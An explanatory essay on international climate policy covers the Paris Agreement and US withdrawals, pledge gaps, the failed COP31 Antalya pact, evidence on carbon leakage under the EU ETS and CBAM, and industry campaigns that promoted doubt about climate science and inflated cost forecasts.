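In 2017, Trump said the agreement was mostly about "other countries gaining a financial advantage over the United States", and complained that it let China build coal plants while America could not. In E&E News's *So long, Paris* (2026), the White House said the agreement had wasted taxpayers' money and "stifled economic growth". These complaints about competition and cost describe the agreement poorly. It did not forbid any American coal plants, and many lawyers thought Trump could have weakened Obama's target without leaving. Trump has also called climate change a hoax, and someone who believes that sees no shared danger to weigh against competition.

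China stayed in the agreement both times. But rivalry interrupted its climate talks with the United States in August 2022, when China suspended them to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The talks resumed within months, and in November 2023 both countries said their 2035 targets would cover all greenhouse gases, not just CO2.

China and the United States have meanwhile reversed roles in the argument over transparency. China submitted its first report under the new rules at the end of 2024. A few months later, the United States missed the UNFCCC deadline for its annual emissions inventory.

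### Have the pledges reduced emissions?

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares pledges with the Paris goals each year. Its 2026 report, summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), puts greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, about the same as in 2024. Meeting current pledges in full would cut emissions by 11–15% by 2035, but keeping warming below 2°C would take a cut of about 24%. UNEP says the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C. For warming to peak at 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, emissions would need to fall by 45%.

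Only about two-thirds of countries had submitted new NDCs, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Submitting one is among the few things the agreement legally requires. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their annual emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

The table shows the warming expected by 2100 under different assumptions. It draws on UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), the 2026 figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*, and *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) by Climate Action Tracker, an independent research group.

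| Assumption | UNEP, 2025 | UNEP, 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Countries meet their 2030 and 2035 pledges | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| They also meet every net-zero promise | – | – | 1.9°C |

UNEP's estimate of warming under countries' pledges rose in 2026, largely because the United States had abandoned its own pledge. Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, reports an increase of 0.3°C, while Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) gives about 0.1°C. The figures probably differ because they were calculated from opposite ends of the 2025 range.

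Projected warming has fallen since 2015, when Climate Action Tracker expected about 3.6°C under the policies of the time. The Paris Agreement accounts for only part of that improvement, since solar and wind power have grown faster than even optimistic forecasts predicted. Climate Action Tracker also finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years and that the new 2035 pledges make no meaningful difference.

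The United States missed its pledge to cut emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025. Emissions were about 20% below that level in 2024 and rose in 2025. Harlan attributes the rise to a cold winter and to electricity demand from data centres. President Biden's pledge of a 61–66% cut by 2035 no longer applies.

China reached its 2014 goal for non-fossil energy about five years early. In September 2025, President Xi pledged to cut China's greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035, the first time China had promised an absolute reduction. He also pledged to raise the non-fossil share of energy above 30% and expand wind and solar capacity to 3,600 gigawatts by the same year. But he did not name the peak year or level, so a higher peak would allow higher emissions in 2035.

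If China's emissions peaked in 2025, its pledge would require them to fall by only 0.7–1% a year. The Global Carbon Project expects China's fossil CO2 emissions to fall by 0.9% in 2026, to about 12 billion tonnes, and American emissions to fall by 1.3%, to about 5 billion. China's decline may have begun, but much of the expected fall comes from lower oil use during the Iran conflict, and Chinese coal emissions are still rising slightly. A single year's emissions are a poor guide to whether Paris is working, since the larger percentage fall is expected in the United States, which has left the agreement.

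### Who rejected the Antalya pact?

COP31 was the longest climate conference ever. Turkey and Australia, which jointly led the talks, drafted the "Antalya pact" as a proposed cover decision, a statement of the conference's main political conclusions. The draft included wording on climate finance, oceans and mountain ecosystems (Paul, 2026, *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31*).

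The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed COP31 deal, partly over fossil fuels. Vanuatu's delegates, quoted in Reuters' *COP31 climate talks see no consensus as EU, others reject deal* (2026), called the text's failure to mention fossil fuels "unacceptable" and feared that it would make passing 1.5°C seem normal. Chatterjee and Kung, relying on unnamed sources, say the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They report that the EU claimed that 130 countries supported a roadmap, but that groups including more than 100 developing countries did not back it.

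Some of those countries feared signals that would hurt their economies. Iraq, which depends on oil exports, told the conference that the new language departed from the Paris Agreement. This differs from a competitiveness concern because an oil exporter expects to lose if everyone burns less oil, so a treaty that bound all its competitors equally would make the problem worse. *UN’s COP31 Climate Conference Fizzles Out as Global Policy Divides Deepen* (Berwyn, 2026) also lists carbon capture, which could let countries keep burning fossil fuels, among the unresolved disputes.

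The conference president, Murat Kurum, blamed delegates for getting "hung up on one word or phrase". *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (Yang, 2026) reports that he told them the text could not pass because of objections from the floor. As in Copenhagen, a few objectors could block a text, and governments again failed to agree on how to reform their decision-making.

The failure did less damage than it would have done in 2009, because the Paris Agreement does not depend on a cover decision. Countries still have to submit pledges and reports. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge to have electricity supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035, according to Carbon Brief.

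### Did Paris overcome competition or avoid it?

Supporters can argue that the Paris Agreement overcame concerns about competitiveness. The two largest emitters, China and the United States, accepted a common system, and almost every other government joined them. China stayed when the United States left, though a government driven by fear of competitors should at least have been tempted to leave too.

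Sceptics reply that Paris required little that competition would have blocked. Each government chose its own target, so the agreement could not impose costs on a steel mill that its foreign rival avoided unless the mill's government agreed. Meeting every 2030 and 2035 pledge would lower warming by only 0.1–0.2°C compared with current policies. This comparison understates what Paris achieved, because some current policies exist partly to meet earlier pledges. It still suggests that governments have mostly promised what they already planned to do.

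The sceptics have the stronger case on emissions. China's offer in 2014 suited its plans for cleaner air and more clean energy, and it has given up little by staying in the agreement. China's target under the same agreement was also not enough to prevent the American exits.

China made a real concession on sovereignty by accepting verification under the Paris Agreement. In 2009, it resisted outside review even of voluntary pledges, but under Paris it sends its figures to international experts under common rules. The change added almost nothing to Chinese industry's costs, however.

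## Did climate policy drive industry and emissions abroad?

In 1997, American senators warned that limiting emissions would send factories to countries without limits. The United States never adopted national limits, but the European Union did. Since 2005, its Emissions Trading System (ETS) has required power stations and heavy industry to surrender a permit for every tonne of CO2 they emit. The EU caps the number of permits and lets companies trade them, which creates a carbon price. Researchers can use two decades of European data to check how much of the senators' warning came true.

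### What counts as leakage?

The leakage rate compares the rise in emissions that a policy causes abroad with the cut it achieves at home:

leakage rate = extra emissions abroad ÷ emissions cut at home

If Europe cuts its emissions by 100 million tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 12 million as a result, the leakage rate is 12% and global emissions still fall by 88 million tonnes. A policy raises global emissions only if the leakage rate exceeds 100%.

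Emissions can leak abroad when a European steel mill loses orders to a foreign mill that pays no carbon price. They can also leak when the owner keeps the European mill running but builds the next one in another country, which takes years to show up in trade figures. Finally, when Europe burns less coal and oil, world prices fall and other countries burn more. This can happen without any European firm losing a sale, so leakage through fuel prices does not confirm a competitiveness concern.

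Jobs can also disappear without leakage. If carmakers use less steel because it has become expensive, steelworkers lose work even though no foreign mill produces more. A trade union and an environmental group therefore need different figures, and politicians who cite "leakage" often mean lost jobs.

### What did the models predict?

Economists first estimated leakage with computer models of the world economy. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Rutherford and Balistreri, 2012) compared several models using the same data and the same policy, in which developed countries cut their emissions enough to lower the world total by 10%. The leakage rate ranged from 5% to 19% and averaged 12%. Output in those countries' energy-intensive, heavily traded industries fell by an average of 2.8%.

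The modellers then added a border carbon adjustment, including refunds of the carbon price for exporters. The average leakage rate fell to 8%, and the loss of output shrank to 1%. Two-thirds of the leakage remained, probably because much of it came from falling fuel prices, which a border charge does little to prevent.

Other models gave a much wider range. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) cites forecasts of leakage under the Kyoto Protocol that mostly fall between 5% and 40%, but one reaches 130%, which would mean that Kyoto increased global emissions. The results depend heavily on assumptions, such as how readily customers switch to foreign suppliers, so evidence from actual trade is more useful.

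### What happened once the policies were in force?

Aichele and Felbermayr looked for that evidence in trade between 40 countries in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. They estimated the CO2 that each country emitted to make the goods it sold to each other country, including emissions from suppliers such as power stations. They examined how these flows changed when one country in a pair took on a Kyoto target and the other did not. A country with a target imported about 8% more carbon from a country without one than it otherwise would have. Using a more cautious method, they estimated 2%. The increase was largest in carbon-intensive industries such as basic metals and paper.

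The 8% measures the change in imported carbon, not the leakage rate, which is the share of a domestic cut that leaked. Suppose a country imports goods whose production emitted 10 million tonnes of CO2, and Kyoto raises that by 8%, or 0.8 million tonnes. The leakage rate through trade is 16% if Kyoto also cut the country's own emissions by 5 million tonnes, but 80% if it cut them by only 1 million. Aichele and Felbermayr could not estimate the domestic cut, so they could not calculate the rate. Their estimate fell from 8% to about 3% when they left out China and the former communist countries, whose economies were changing quickly for other reasons.

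Most early studies of the EU's carbon price found no leakage. In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan (2019) combined permit records with data on the carbon and value of traded goods. They tested four measures of how strict the policy was and found no evidence that it had shifted production abroad. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) studied firms that should find it easiest to move production because they already operate in several countries. They did not find that these firms had moved emissions out of Europe.

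*Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2025) compared French manufacturers in the ETS with similar firms outside it, using data from 1996 to 2012. According to a summary by Mirova, an asset manager, the regulated firms cut their emissions by 14% in the system's first phase and 16% in its second, with no detectable loss of jobs or output. Moving dirty production abroad would normally have reduced output in France, so the firms probably became cleaner.

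A newer study, *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025), did find leakage among the customers of regulated firms. It examined where French manufacturers bought materials such as steel, cement and chemicals, using imports of products that the ETS did not cover as a comparison. By 2019, the average firm got 34% of its imports of regulated products from outside the EU, compared with an estimated 29.7% without the policy. Coster and colleagues think Naegele and Zaklan missed this shift because the earlier study's data ended in 2011, and the effect becomes statistically significant only from 2013.

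The timing also makes the cause uncertain, because permits cost only about €5 in 2013, far less than in 2008. French firms may have been preparing for higher prices, but China also had a growing surplus of cheap steel in those years, which could have produced much the same pattern. The 4.3-point increase is a change in where firms buy, so it is not a leakage rate.

The United States had no national carbon price to study, so Aldy and Pizer (2015) used energy prices instead in *The Competitiveness Impacts of Climate Change Mitigation Policies*. They estimated how output and net imports in about 450 American manufacturing industries had responded to changes in domestic energy prices since the 1970s, then used those estimates to calculate the effect of a US-only carbon price of $15 per tonne of CO2.

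In the most energy-intensive industries, output would fall by as much as 5%, but net imports would rise by an amount equal to only about 0.8% of production. Customers would do without most of the lost output rather than buy it from abroad, so a border charge could prevent only about a sixth of the loss. Even a 5% fall is small compared with the normal variation in American manufacturing, where an industry's annual growth rate typically differed from the average by about 13 percentage points.

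### Why were the effects so small?

The simplest explanation is that firms paid very little. EU permits stayed below about €30 until 2020 and cost less than €10 for most of 2012–2017. *Early signs that the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU–India steel trade* (Vriz, Taschini and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on leakage as mixed and points out that many studies covered periods of low prices, free permits and other support for industry.

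The EU gave free permits to industries that it considered likely to lose business abroad. An industry could qualify through high carbon costs, heavy trade with the rest of the world, or a combination of the two. The Dutch research consultancy CE Delft reports in *Carbon leakage and the future of the EU ETS market* (2013) that 60% of manufacturing and mining sectors qualified in 2009, and that they produced 95% of the emissions. The test was so generous that many industries received free permits even though they were never likely to leave.

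Free permits still give firms a reason to cut emissions, because a firm that pollutes less can sell the permits it no longer needs. But the EU bases the number of free permits on a plant's output, so a company that closes a plant and moves production abroad loses that plant's free permits, which gives it a reason to stay.

The studies also cover a short time compared with the life of a factory. Aldy and Pizer measured responses over one to three years, but a blast furnace can run for decades if its owner keeps relining it. A carbon price may have little effect on an existing furnace but still determine where the company builds the next one.

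### What does carbon add to the cost of steel?

A mill that makes steel from iron ore and coal emits roughly 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. The EU's official carbon price for imports, which follows the price of its permits, was €82.32 per tonne of CO2 in the third quarter of 2026 (Crane, 2026, *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*). If the mill had to buy every permit, it would pay about €165 per tonne of steel, or about a quarter of its revenue at an illustrative steel price of €650.

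Now suppose the mill starts with free permits for 1.6 of those 2 tonnes. It pays €33 for permits to cover the other 0.4. Under the EU's 2023 law, free permits for steel and other goods covered by the border charge decrease every year from 2026 and end in 2034. The table shows how this changes the mill's costs at a constant carbon price.

| Year | Free permits per tonne of steel | Carbon cost per tonne of steel | Share of a €650 steel price |
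|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.60 | €33 | 5% |
| 2026 | 1.56 | €36 | 6% |
| 2030 | 0.82 | €97 | 15% |
| 2034 | 0 | €165 | 25% |

At the €5 price of 2013, the same mill would have paid €2 with free permits and €10 without them. With costs that low, it is not surprising that researchers found few mills leaving. But €165 is usually more than it costs to ship a tonne of steel from Asia to Europe, so shipping costs would no longer protect the mill from a foreign rival that paid no carbon price.

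Few industries are this exposed. Even within steel, a mill that melts scrap in an electric furnace emits less than a third as much. Cement would face an even larger increase relative to its price, but it is cheap and heavy, so imports mainly threaten plants near ports. Fertiliser makers use natural gas as a raw material, aluminium smelters use a lot of electricity, and both products are easy to ship. For most other manufacturers, energy is a small part of total costs.

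### How does the EU charge imports?

The EU is phasing out free permits and replacing them with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report the emissions from making these goods. Since January 2026, they have owed money on these imports.

An importer's bill depends on how much CO2 the foreign producer emitted. The EU reduces that figure to account for the free permits that European producers still receive, multiplies the remainder by the carbon price, and deducts any carbon price the producer paid at home. In the example above, an importer would owe €36 in 2026 for steel that caused 2 tonnes of emissions, the same as a European producer. For steel that caused 3 tonnes, the importer would owe €119 in 2026 and €247 in 2034. The actual calculation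 uses separate benchmarks for each product, and default values when an importer lacks reliable data from the factory.

Importers have not yet paid anything. The EU will start selling certificates for 2026 imports on 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). The certificate price varies by quarter and was €75.36 in the first quarter of 2026 (Carew, 2026, *CBAM Certificate Index ends second quarter at €75.28 per tCO2e*).

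In November 2026, the EU set rules for deducting carbon prices paid abroad from the charge under its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), and named Turkey's new emissions trading system among those that qualify (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). Turkey has a lot at stake as the second-largest exporter of CBAM-covered goods to the EU by weight (Oral 2026, *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*). The deduction gives any exporting country a reason to price carbon itself, because its own treasury can collect money that would otherwise go to Europe.

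The charge protects European industry from imports, but it does not protect a German mill when it sells steel in Turkey. *Carbon tariffs, emissions leakage, and production relocation* notes that the EU offers exporters no refund, although the Commission announced plans in 2025 to reduce the risk of leakage through lost exports.

### Has the border charge changed anything yet?

Some firms reacted before they owed any money. Vriz and colleagues matched the export records of Indian steel companies with estimates of their factories' emissions. During the reporting phase, high-emission companies significantly reduced their sales to the EU, while low-emission companies maintained theirs.

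The EU intended this result, but it may not have lowered global emissions. India sells only a small part of its steel to Europe, so it could send its cleanest steel there and its dirtiest elsewhere without changing how much of each it makes. The result does show that the charge can protect European mills from the dirtiest competitors.

Coster and colleagues simulated the effects of a €100 carbon price once firms pay it in full. Without a border charge, the emissions from making the inputs that French manufacturers buy fell by only 0.4%, partly because firms switched to foreign suppliers. With a border charge, they fell by 3.1%, and firms shifted back towards French suppliers. Prices of French manufactured goods rose by 1.4% with the charge and 0.9% without it. The model covers only France and keeps total spending there fixed, so it cannot be used to estimate the effect on global emissions.

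### Why do China and India object?

China and India call the EU's carbon border charge a unilateral trade barrier. The EU designed it alone, whereas members of the ozone treaty agreed on their trade restrictions together. China and India also argue that the charge violates the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), because it applies Europe's carbon price to producers in much poorer countries and lets Europe keep the revenue. They can cite the UNFCCC's provision that climate measures should not be a disguised restriction on trade.

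The EU replies that it treats foreign steel the same as its own and charges only for goods sold in Europe. This reasonably answers the accusation of protectionism, at least while exporters get full credit for free permits and carbon prices at home. It answers the fairness objection less well, because CBDR was meant to keep rich and poor countries from having to bear the same burden.

The models support part of the complaint. In Böhringer and colleagues' comparison, the countries that cut emissions lost three times as much GDP as everyone else without a border charge, but the two groups lost equal amounts with one. The charge lowered the total cost of the policy by only about 8%, so it mainly moved costs onto countries that had not agreed to cut their emissions. Those simulations covered all developed countries, and the EU's charge applies to far less trade, but it should shift costs in the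 same direction. The EU could offset this by returning the revenue to poorer exporters.

China has another reason to object. Its national carbon market has charged far less than Europe's, so its exporters get only a small deduction. China could reduce their bills by raising its own carbon price, but Chinese producers would then also pay more on the steel they sell at home, which is most of what they make.

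### Which fears were justified?

The carbon prices firms actually paid did not cause the feared exodus in most of European industry. The best evidence that business moved abroad is the 4.3-point shift in French purchasing, and even that may partly reflect cheap Chinese steel. The Bundesbank's *Climate policy is costly for firms* (2026) finds that recent changes to EU carbon pricing measurably hurt the finances of regulated firms, but describes the effect as manageable.

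The fear is much more justified for producers of primary steel, aluminium and fertiliser, and for cement plants near the coast, if they face a high carbon price without protection. In the steel example, carbon costs pass 10% of the selling price at about €33 per tonne of CO2 if the mill gets no free permits, but only at about €163 if it gets 1.6 free permits per tonne of steel. European carbon prices are now well above €33, and the number of free permits is falling.

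Industry has responded by asking for more free permits. Neder's *EU ETS amendments* (2026), written for the campaign group Sandbag, reports that the European Commission's July 2026 proposal and a draft by the European Parliament's lead negotiator would both increase them. A compromise text leaked in November also made concessions on free permits, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026). Governments are split. In September, five pressed for lower carbon costs for industry, while in November, eight defended the carbon market against calls for delay.

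This fits the expectation that opposition softens when governments protect exposed industries and returns when they stop. But firms have good reason to exaggerate the risk that climate policy will drive them abroad. A mill that makes 4 million tonnes of steel a year and receives 1.6 free permits per tonne gets a subsidy worth about €530 million a year at current permit prices. Its owner would want to keep that money even with no intention of leaving. *EU ETS free allowances* (Gompertz, Cowley and Gallagher, 2026) describes a surplus of free permits, so at least some producers have received more than they needed.

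Whether the American senators' fears about Kyoto were justified also depended on the carbon price. The White House's forecast worked out at $4 to $6 per tonne of CO2, which would have added roughly $8 to $13 to the cost of a tonne of steel. The highest official forecast, $95 per tonne of CO2, would have added about $190, close to half the price of steel at the time.

Frank Murkowski had feared that Kyoto would hurt American aluminium plants. The United States stayed out of the treaty and had no national carbon price, but its production of primary aluminium still fell by about half between 1997 and 2010.

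## How much did organised doubt about the science strengthen the case for delay?

American opponents of Kyoto rarely argued about cost alone. Many also argued that the danger might not be real, and the two arguments reinforce each other. Suppose a climate policy would cost $100 billion and prevent $300 billion of damage if scientists are right about warming. The policy is worthwhile if the chance that they are right is above one in three, so a voter who puts the chance at 80% will support it. The voter will still support it if an industry group lowers that estimate to 50%, or if the group instead convinces the voter that the cost is $200 billion, which raises the threshold to 67%. If the group does both, the voter will oppose the policy, because 50% is below 67%.

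Uncertainty about climate damage can leave the case for acting unchanged. If the damage is equally likely to be $100 billion or $500 billion, it averages $300 billion, and the case for acting is as strong as if that figure were certain. Uncertainty favours delay when people count uncertain damage as zero but count the forecast cost of acting in full. Fear of foreign competitors can then decide the matter, because lost jobs and factories are the only harm left to consider.

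### Which doubts were honest?

Scientists had real doubts in the early years. In 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, expected detecting human-caused warming beyond doubt to take a decade or more. In its later reports, the IPCC grew steadily more confident that humans were warming the climate.

| IPCC report | Conclusion about human influence | Probability |
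|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The evidence "suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | None given |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | 66–90% |
| 2007 | They very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Over 90% |
| 2013 | Humans are extremely likely to be the main cause of that warming | Over 95% |
| 2021 | Humans have "unequivocally" warmed the air, oceans and land | Stated as fact |

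Only the 1995 conclusion was available when the Senate debated the Byrd–Hagel resolution in July 1997. At the time, thermometers on the ground showed warming while satellites showed slight cooling, and Senator Hagel cited the satellites. Researchers later traced much of the gap to errors caused by the satellites' changing orbits, and the corrected records show warming. A senator who mentioned the discrepancy in 1997 could have been sincere.

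Scientists also learned to connect warming to individual disasters. They use climate models to compare how often an event would occur in today's climate and in one without human emissions. If a heatwave's yearly probability has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250, emissions have made it four times as likely and account for 75% of the present risk (1 − 0.001/0.004). In 2004, Peter Stott and colleagues concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a heatwave like Europe's in 2003. In 2021, the research group World Weather Attribution took only days to conclude that a record heatwave in western North America would have been virtually impossible without climate change. The method works best for heat and is less reliable for droughts and storms. It came too late for the Kyoto debate, but it has since made the harm harder to dismiss as distant.

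Expressing uncertainty about the science does not by itself show bad faith. Better evidence would be that a group kept promoting doubts its own experts had told it were weak, or that it set out to spread doubt to block a policy. Historians need private documents to establish either, and lawsuits, leaks and archives have produced quite a few.

### The coalition and its own scientists

The National Association of Manufacturers founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose mandatory limits on emissions. The coalition grew from 16 members to a peak of 79 within two years, according to *Advocating inaction*, Brulle's (2022) history of the group. Its own budget was small, and it spent $8.3 million from 1994 to 2001. By 1990, it had settled on three arguments: the science was uncertain, limits would hurt the economy, and developing countries had to take part.

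Electric utilities made up about 22% of the members on average. A power station in Ohio does not lose customers to one in China, so these companies had reasons other than foreign competition to oppose limits.

At the 1992 Rio conference, the coalition argued that developing countries should cut emissions at the same time as rich ones. Brulle believes it made this demand because developing countries would refuse, which would rule out binding cuts for everyone. He relies on a book by Jeremy Leggett, a former Greenpeace campaigner, so the motive is less certain than the demand. Industry was therefore already asking for equal treatment of rich and developing countries five years before the Byrd–Hagel resolution.

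In December 1995, the coalition received a draft paper from its own scientific advisers that rejected the main arguments of scientists who disputed human-caused warming. The draft said that the potential effect of human emissions on climate "cannot be denied", but also that nobody could yet predict the size or timing of the change. This is somewhat more guarded than Brulle's description of the draft as accepting human-caused warming as an established fact. The coalition nonetheless continued to promote the scientists whose arguments its advisers had rejected.

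The coalition also joined an attack on Ben Santer, who led the IPCC chapter behind the 1995 conclusion. Critics accused him of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. The attack failed to persuade its main audience. The IPCC's chairman defended Santer, governments endorsed the report in Geneva in July 1996, and BP left the coalition that October. An IPCC official told Brulle that the effort was "totally ineffective".

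The coalition then relied more on arguments about costs and China. In September 1997, it and several trade associations launched a $13 million advertising campaign against the coming treaty, with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". Someone who fully accepted the science could have agreed with that slogan.

### A plan to make uncertainty common knowledge

A few months after the Kyoto conference, the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, brought together a team to plan a campaign about climate science. According to Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan*, the team's members came from Exxon, Chevron, the utility Southern Company, and conservative and libertarian groups. Their multimillion-dollar plan targeted journalists, policymakers and teachers.

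The American Petroleum Institute's *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* described a campaign to get most Americans to recognise "significant uncertainties" in climate science and therefore raise questions with Congress. One criterion for victory was that "average citizens" would recognise these uncertainties. The team planned to poll the public before and during the campaign to measure its progress.

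The plan leaked in April 1998. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Climate Science vs. Fossil Fuel Fiction* (2015) describes it as a draft, and industry officials said at the time that their organisations had not formally approved it. The plan is strong evidence of what its drafters wanted, but much weaker evidence of what they did. It cannot explain the Senate's vote, which took place nine months before the leak.

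### How good were Exxon's forecasts?

Exxon employed its own climate scientists, whose projections can now be compared with the warming that followed. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected every known temperature projection that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. The 16 projections came from seven internal memos and five published papers. Company scientists helped produce 12 of them and took the other four from outside research.

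Supran and colleagues digitised the old graphs and compared each projected trend with the warming that followed. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference was within the margin of error.

- **Accuracy:** Ten of the 16 projections were accurate. Several came from the same graph, and if each graph or table counts once, ten of 12 were accurate. The headline range of 63–83% comes from these two counts.
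- **Errors:** Of the six inaccurate projections, four forecast too little warming and two too much.
- **Average warming:** The projections averaged 0.20°C per decade, with a margin of 0.04°C, about the same as those of academic and government scientists.
- **Skill:** On a scale where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming no warming, the company's own models averaged 72%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored 38–66%.

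Exxon's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. Yet in 2000, the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make "reasonable predictions".

In 2000, Raymond could have known that his own scientists had been making such predictions for two decades and that these broadly agreed with everyone else's, though he could not have known how accurate they would prove. His statement therefore misrepresented the state of research, and would have done so even if the forecasts had later proved wrong.

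ExxonMobil replies that people who say "Exxon knew" have drawn the wrong conclusions. It also points to a New York judge who ruled in 2019 that the state had not proved the company misled investors. That case concerned how Exxon accounted for the cost of future climate rules, not what it told the public about science. The company's better argument is that its scientists published their research, though few voters read the journals it appeared in.

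Supran and his colleagues are not neutral. He and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and the team received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which has supported campaigns against Exxon. Others can check the documents and temperature records used in the comparison, so these connections matter more for the study's account of the company's motives than for its accuracy figures.

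### Who paid for the cost forecasts?

The same companies also planned to emphasise costs. In testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Supran quoted a 1989 Exxon strategy memo that recommended more emphasis on "costs/political realities". From 1991, the API paid the economist David Montgomery and his colleagues, mostly at the consultancy Charles River Associates, to estimate what climate policies would cost. Franta (2021), in *Weaponizing economics*, traces how politicians used these estimates for more than two decades.

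Their first report put the cost of a 20% cut in emissions at 1.7% of national income by 2020. Montgomery claimed that preventing warming would bring no economic benefit before 2100. The API also paid for his estimate that Kyoto would cost over $100 billion a year.

Franta's most useful evidence concerns the model behind the 1997 forecasts:

1. The economists projected how fast emissions would grow without a treaty, and subtracted the treaty's limit to find the cut required.
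2. They assumed that the country would achieve most of the cut by using less energy, and calculated how high prices would have to rise.
3. Once the price was high enough, they allowed a carbon-free energy source to take over. They assumed that it would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times in a more optimistic version.
4. They converted the higher prices into lost output and jobs, and counted no benefit from slower warming or cleaner air.

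A model built this way can only show a loss. Paul Bernstein, one of its authors, told Franta that he thought the economic work was sound but regretted that he could not tell "the whole story". He thought such models should be used to compare ways to reach the same climate goal, not to decide whether to pursue one. He believed that the API knew what kind of answer it would get.

Montgomery was less cautious in 1997, when he told Congress that the uncertainties about cost were "all on the upside". Industry was thus treating uncertainty about warming as a reason to wait, while expecting the worst about costs that were also uncertain.

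Industry money does not explain every high forecast. The government's Energy Information Administration produced a worst case almost four times Montgomery's figure. Bernstein noted that economists at MIT got results similar to his group's, though oil companies helped to fund the economists too. Few economists in 1997 foresaw how cheap solar power would become. Franta has advised lawyers in climate cases. His strongest criticism is that industry representatives and politicians often presented the studies as independent, although the reports acknowledged the API's funding.

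Opponents cited studies by Charles River Associates against climate bills in 2003, 2005, 2007 and 2009. When President Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in 2017, he used job-loss figures from a report that Montgomery, Bernstein and others had written at another consultancy.

### Both arguments in one speech

Hagel opened the 1997 Senate debate by calling the need for a treaty "questionable" and the harm it would cause "certain". He put Jack Kemp's article on lost jobs into the Congressional Record along with one by the physicist Fred Singer, who called global warming "mostly a phantom problem". In his speech, he used both Charles River's forecasts and the doubts of three scientists, but did not mention that the oil industry had paid for the forecasts.

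He used the economic figures to show that American workers would lose to countries outside the treaty, and the scientists' doubts to imply that the country would get nothing in return. In his closing remarks he called the costs "clear and devastating", though they looked uncertain to the government's own economists.

The competitiveness argument did not depend on doubt about the science, since Byrd accepted the science and still made the argument. Speaking straight after Hagel, he said the evidence justified acting at once, but he refused to let developing countries "siphon off American industries". For Byrd, greater certainty about the danger made China's participation more urgent.

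The coalition tried to influence the vote. Its chairman, William O'Keefe, also a senior API official, said it met members of Congress every week and helped Byrd and Hagel gather support. But a lobbyist has reason to exaggerate his success, and the unanimous vote included senators who disagreed about almost everything else. The resolution would probably have passed without any campaign against the science.

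### Did the messages change people's minds?

Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and just after the national debate of autumn 1997, when both the White House and the industry were campaigning. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats moved towards President Clinton's position and strong Republicans moved away from it. The survey could not separate the effect of the industry's advertisements from that of the politicians' speeches.

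Experiments can isolate a message's effect more cleanly. In 2017, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested about 2,000 Americans. People who read that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised their estimate of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. Those who saw a petition claiming that thousands of scientists reject the idea lowered theirs by about nine points. When people saw both messages, the effects almost cancelled out. A campaign may therefore only need to make the experts seem divided, without persuading anyone that warming is false. But the researchers measured beliefs a few minutes after people read the messages, and such effects can fade quickly.

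Messages about cost and fairness probably matter at least as much as doubt about the science. In 2012, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to choose between imaginary climate agreements. Support was higher when an agreement cost less and when more countries took part. The slogan "It's not global and it won't work" appealed to this preference for wide participation, which European voters shared.

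The share of Americans who told Gallup that most scientists believe in global warming rose from 48% in 1997 to 65% in 2008, despite the industry's campaigns. It then fell to 52% by 2010, even though the IPCC had become more confident. A recession, the fight over a climate bill and the publication of stolen emails from climate scientists all happened in those two years, so nobody can attribute the drop to one cause.

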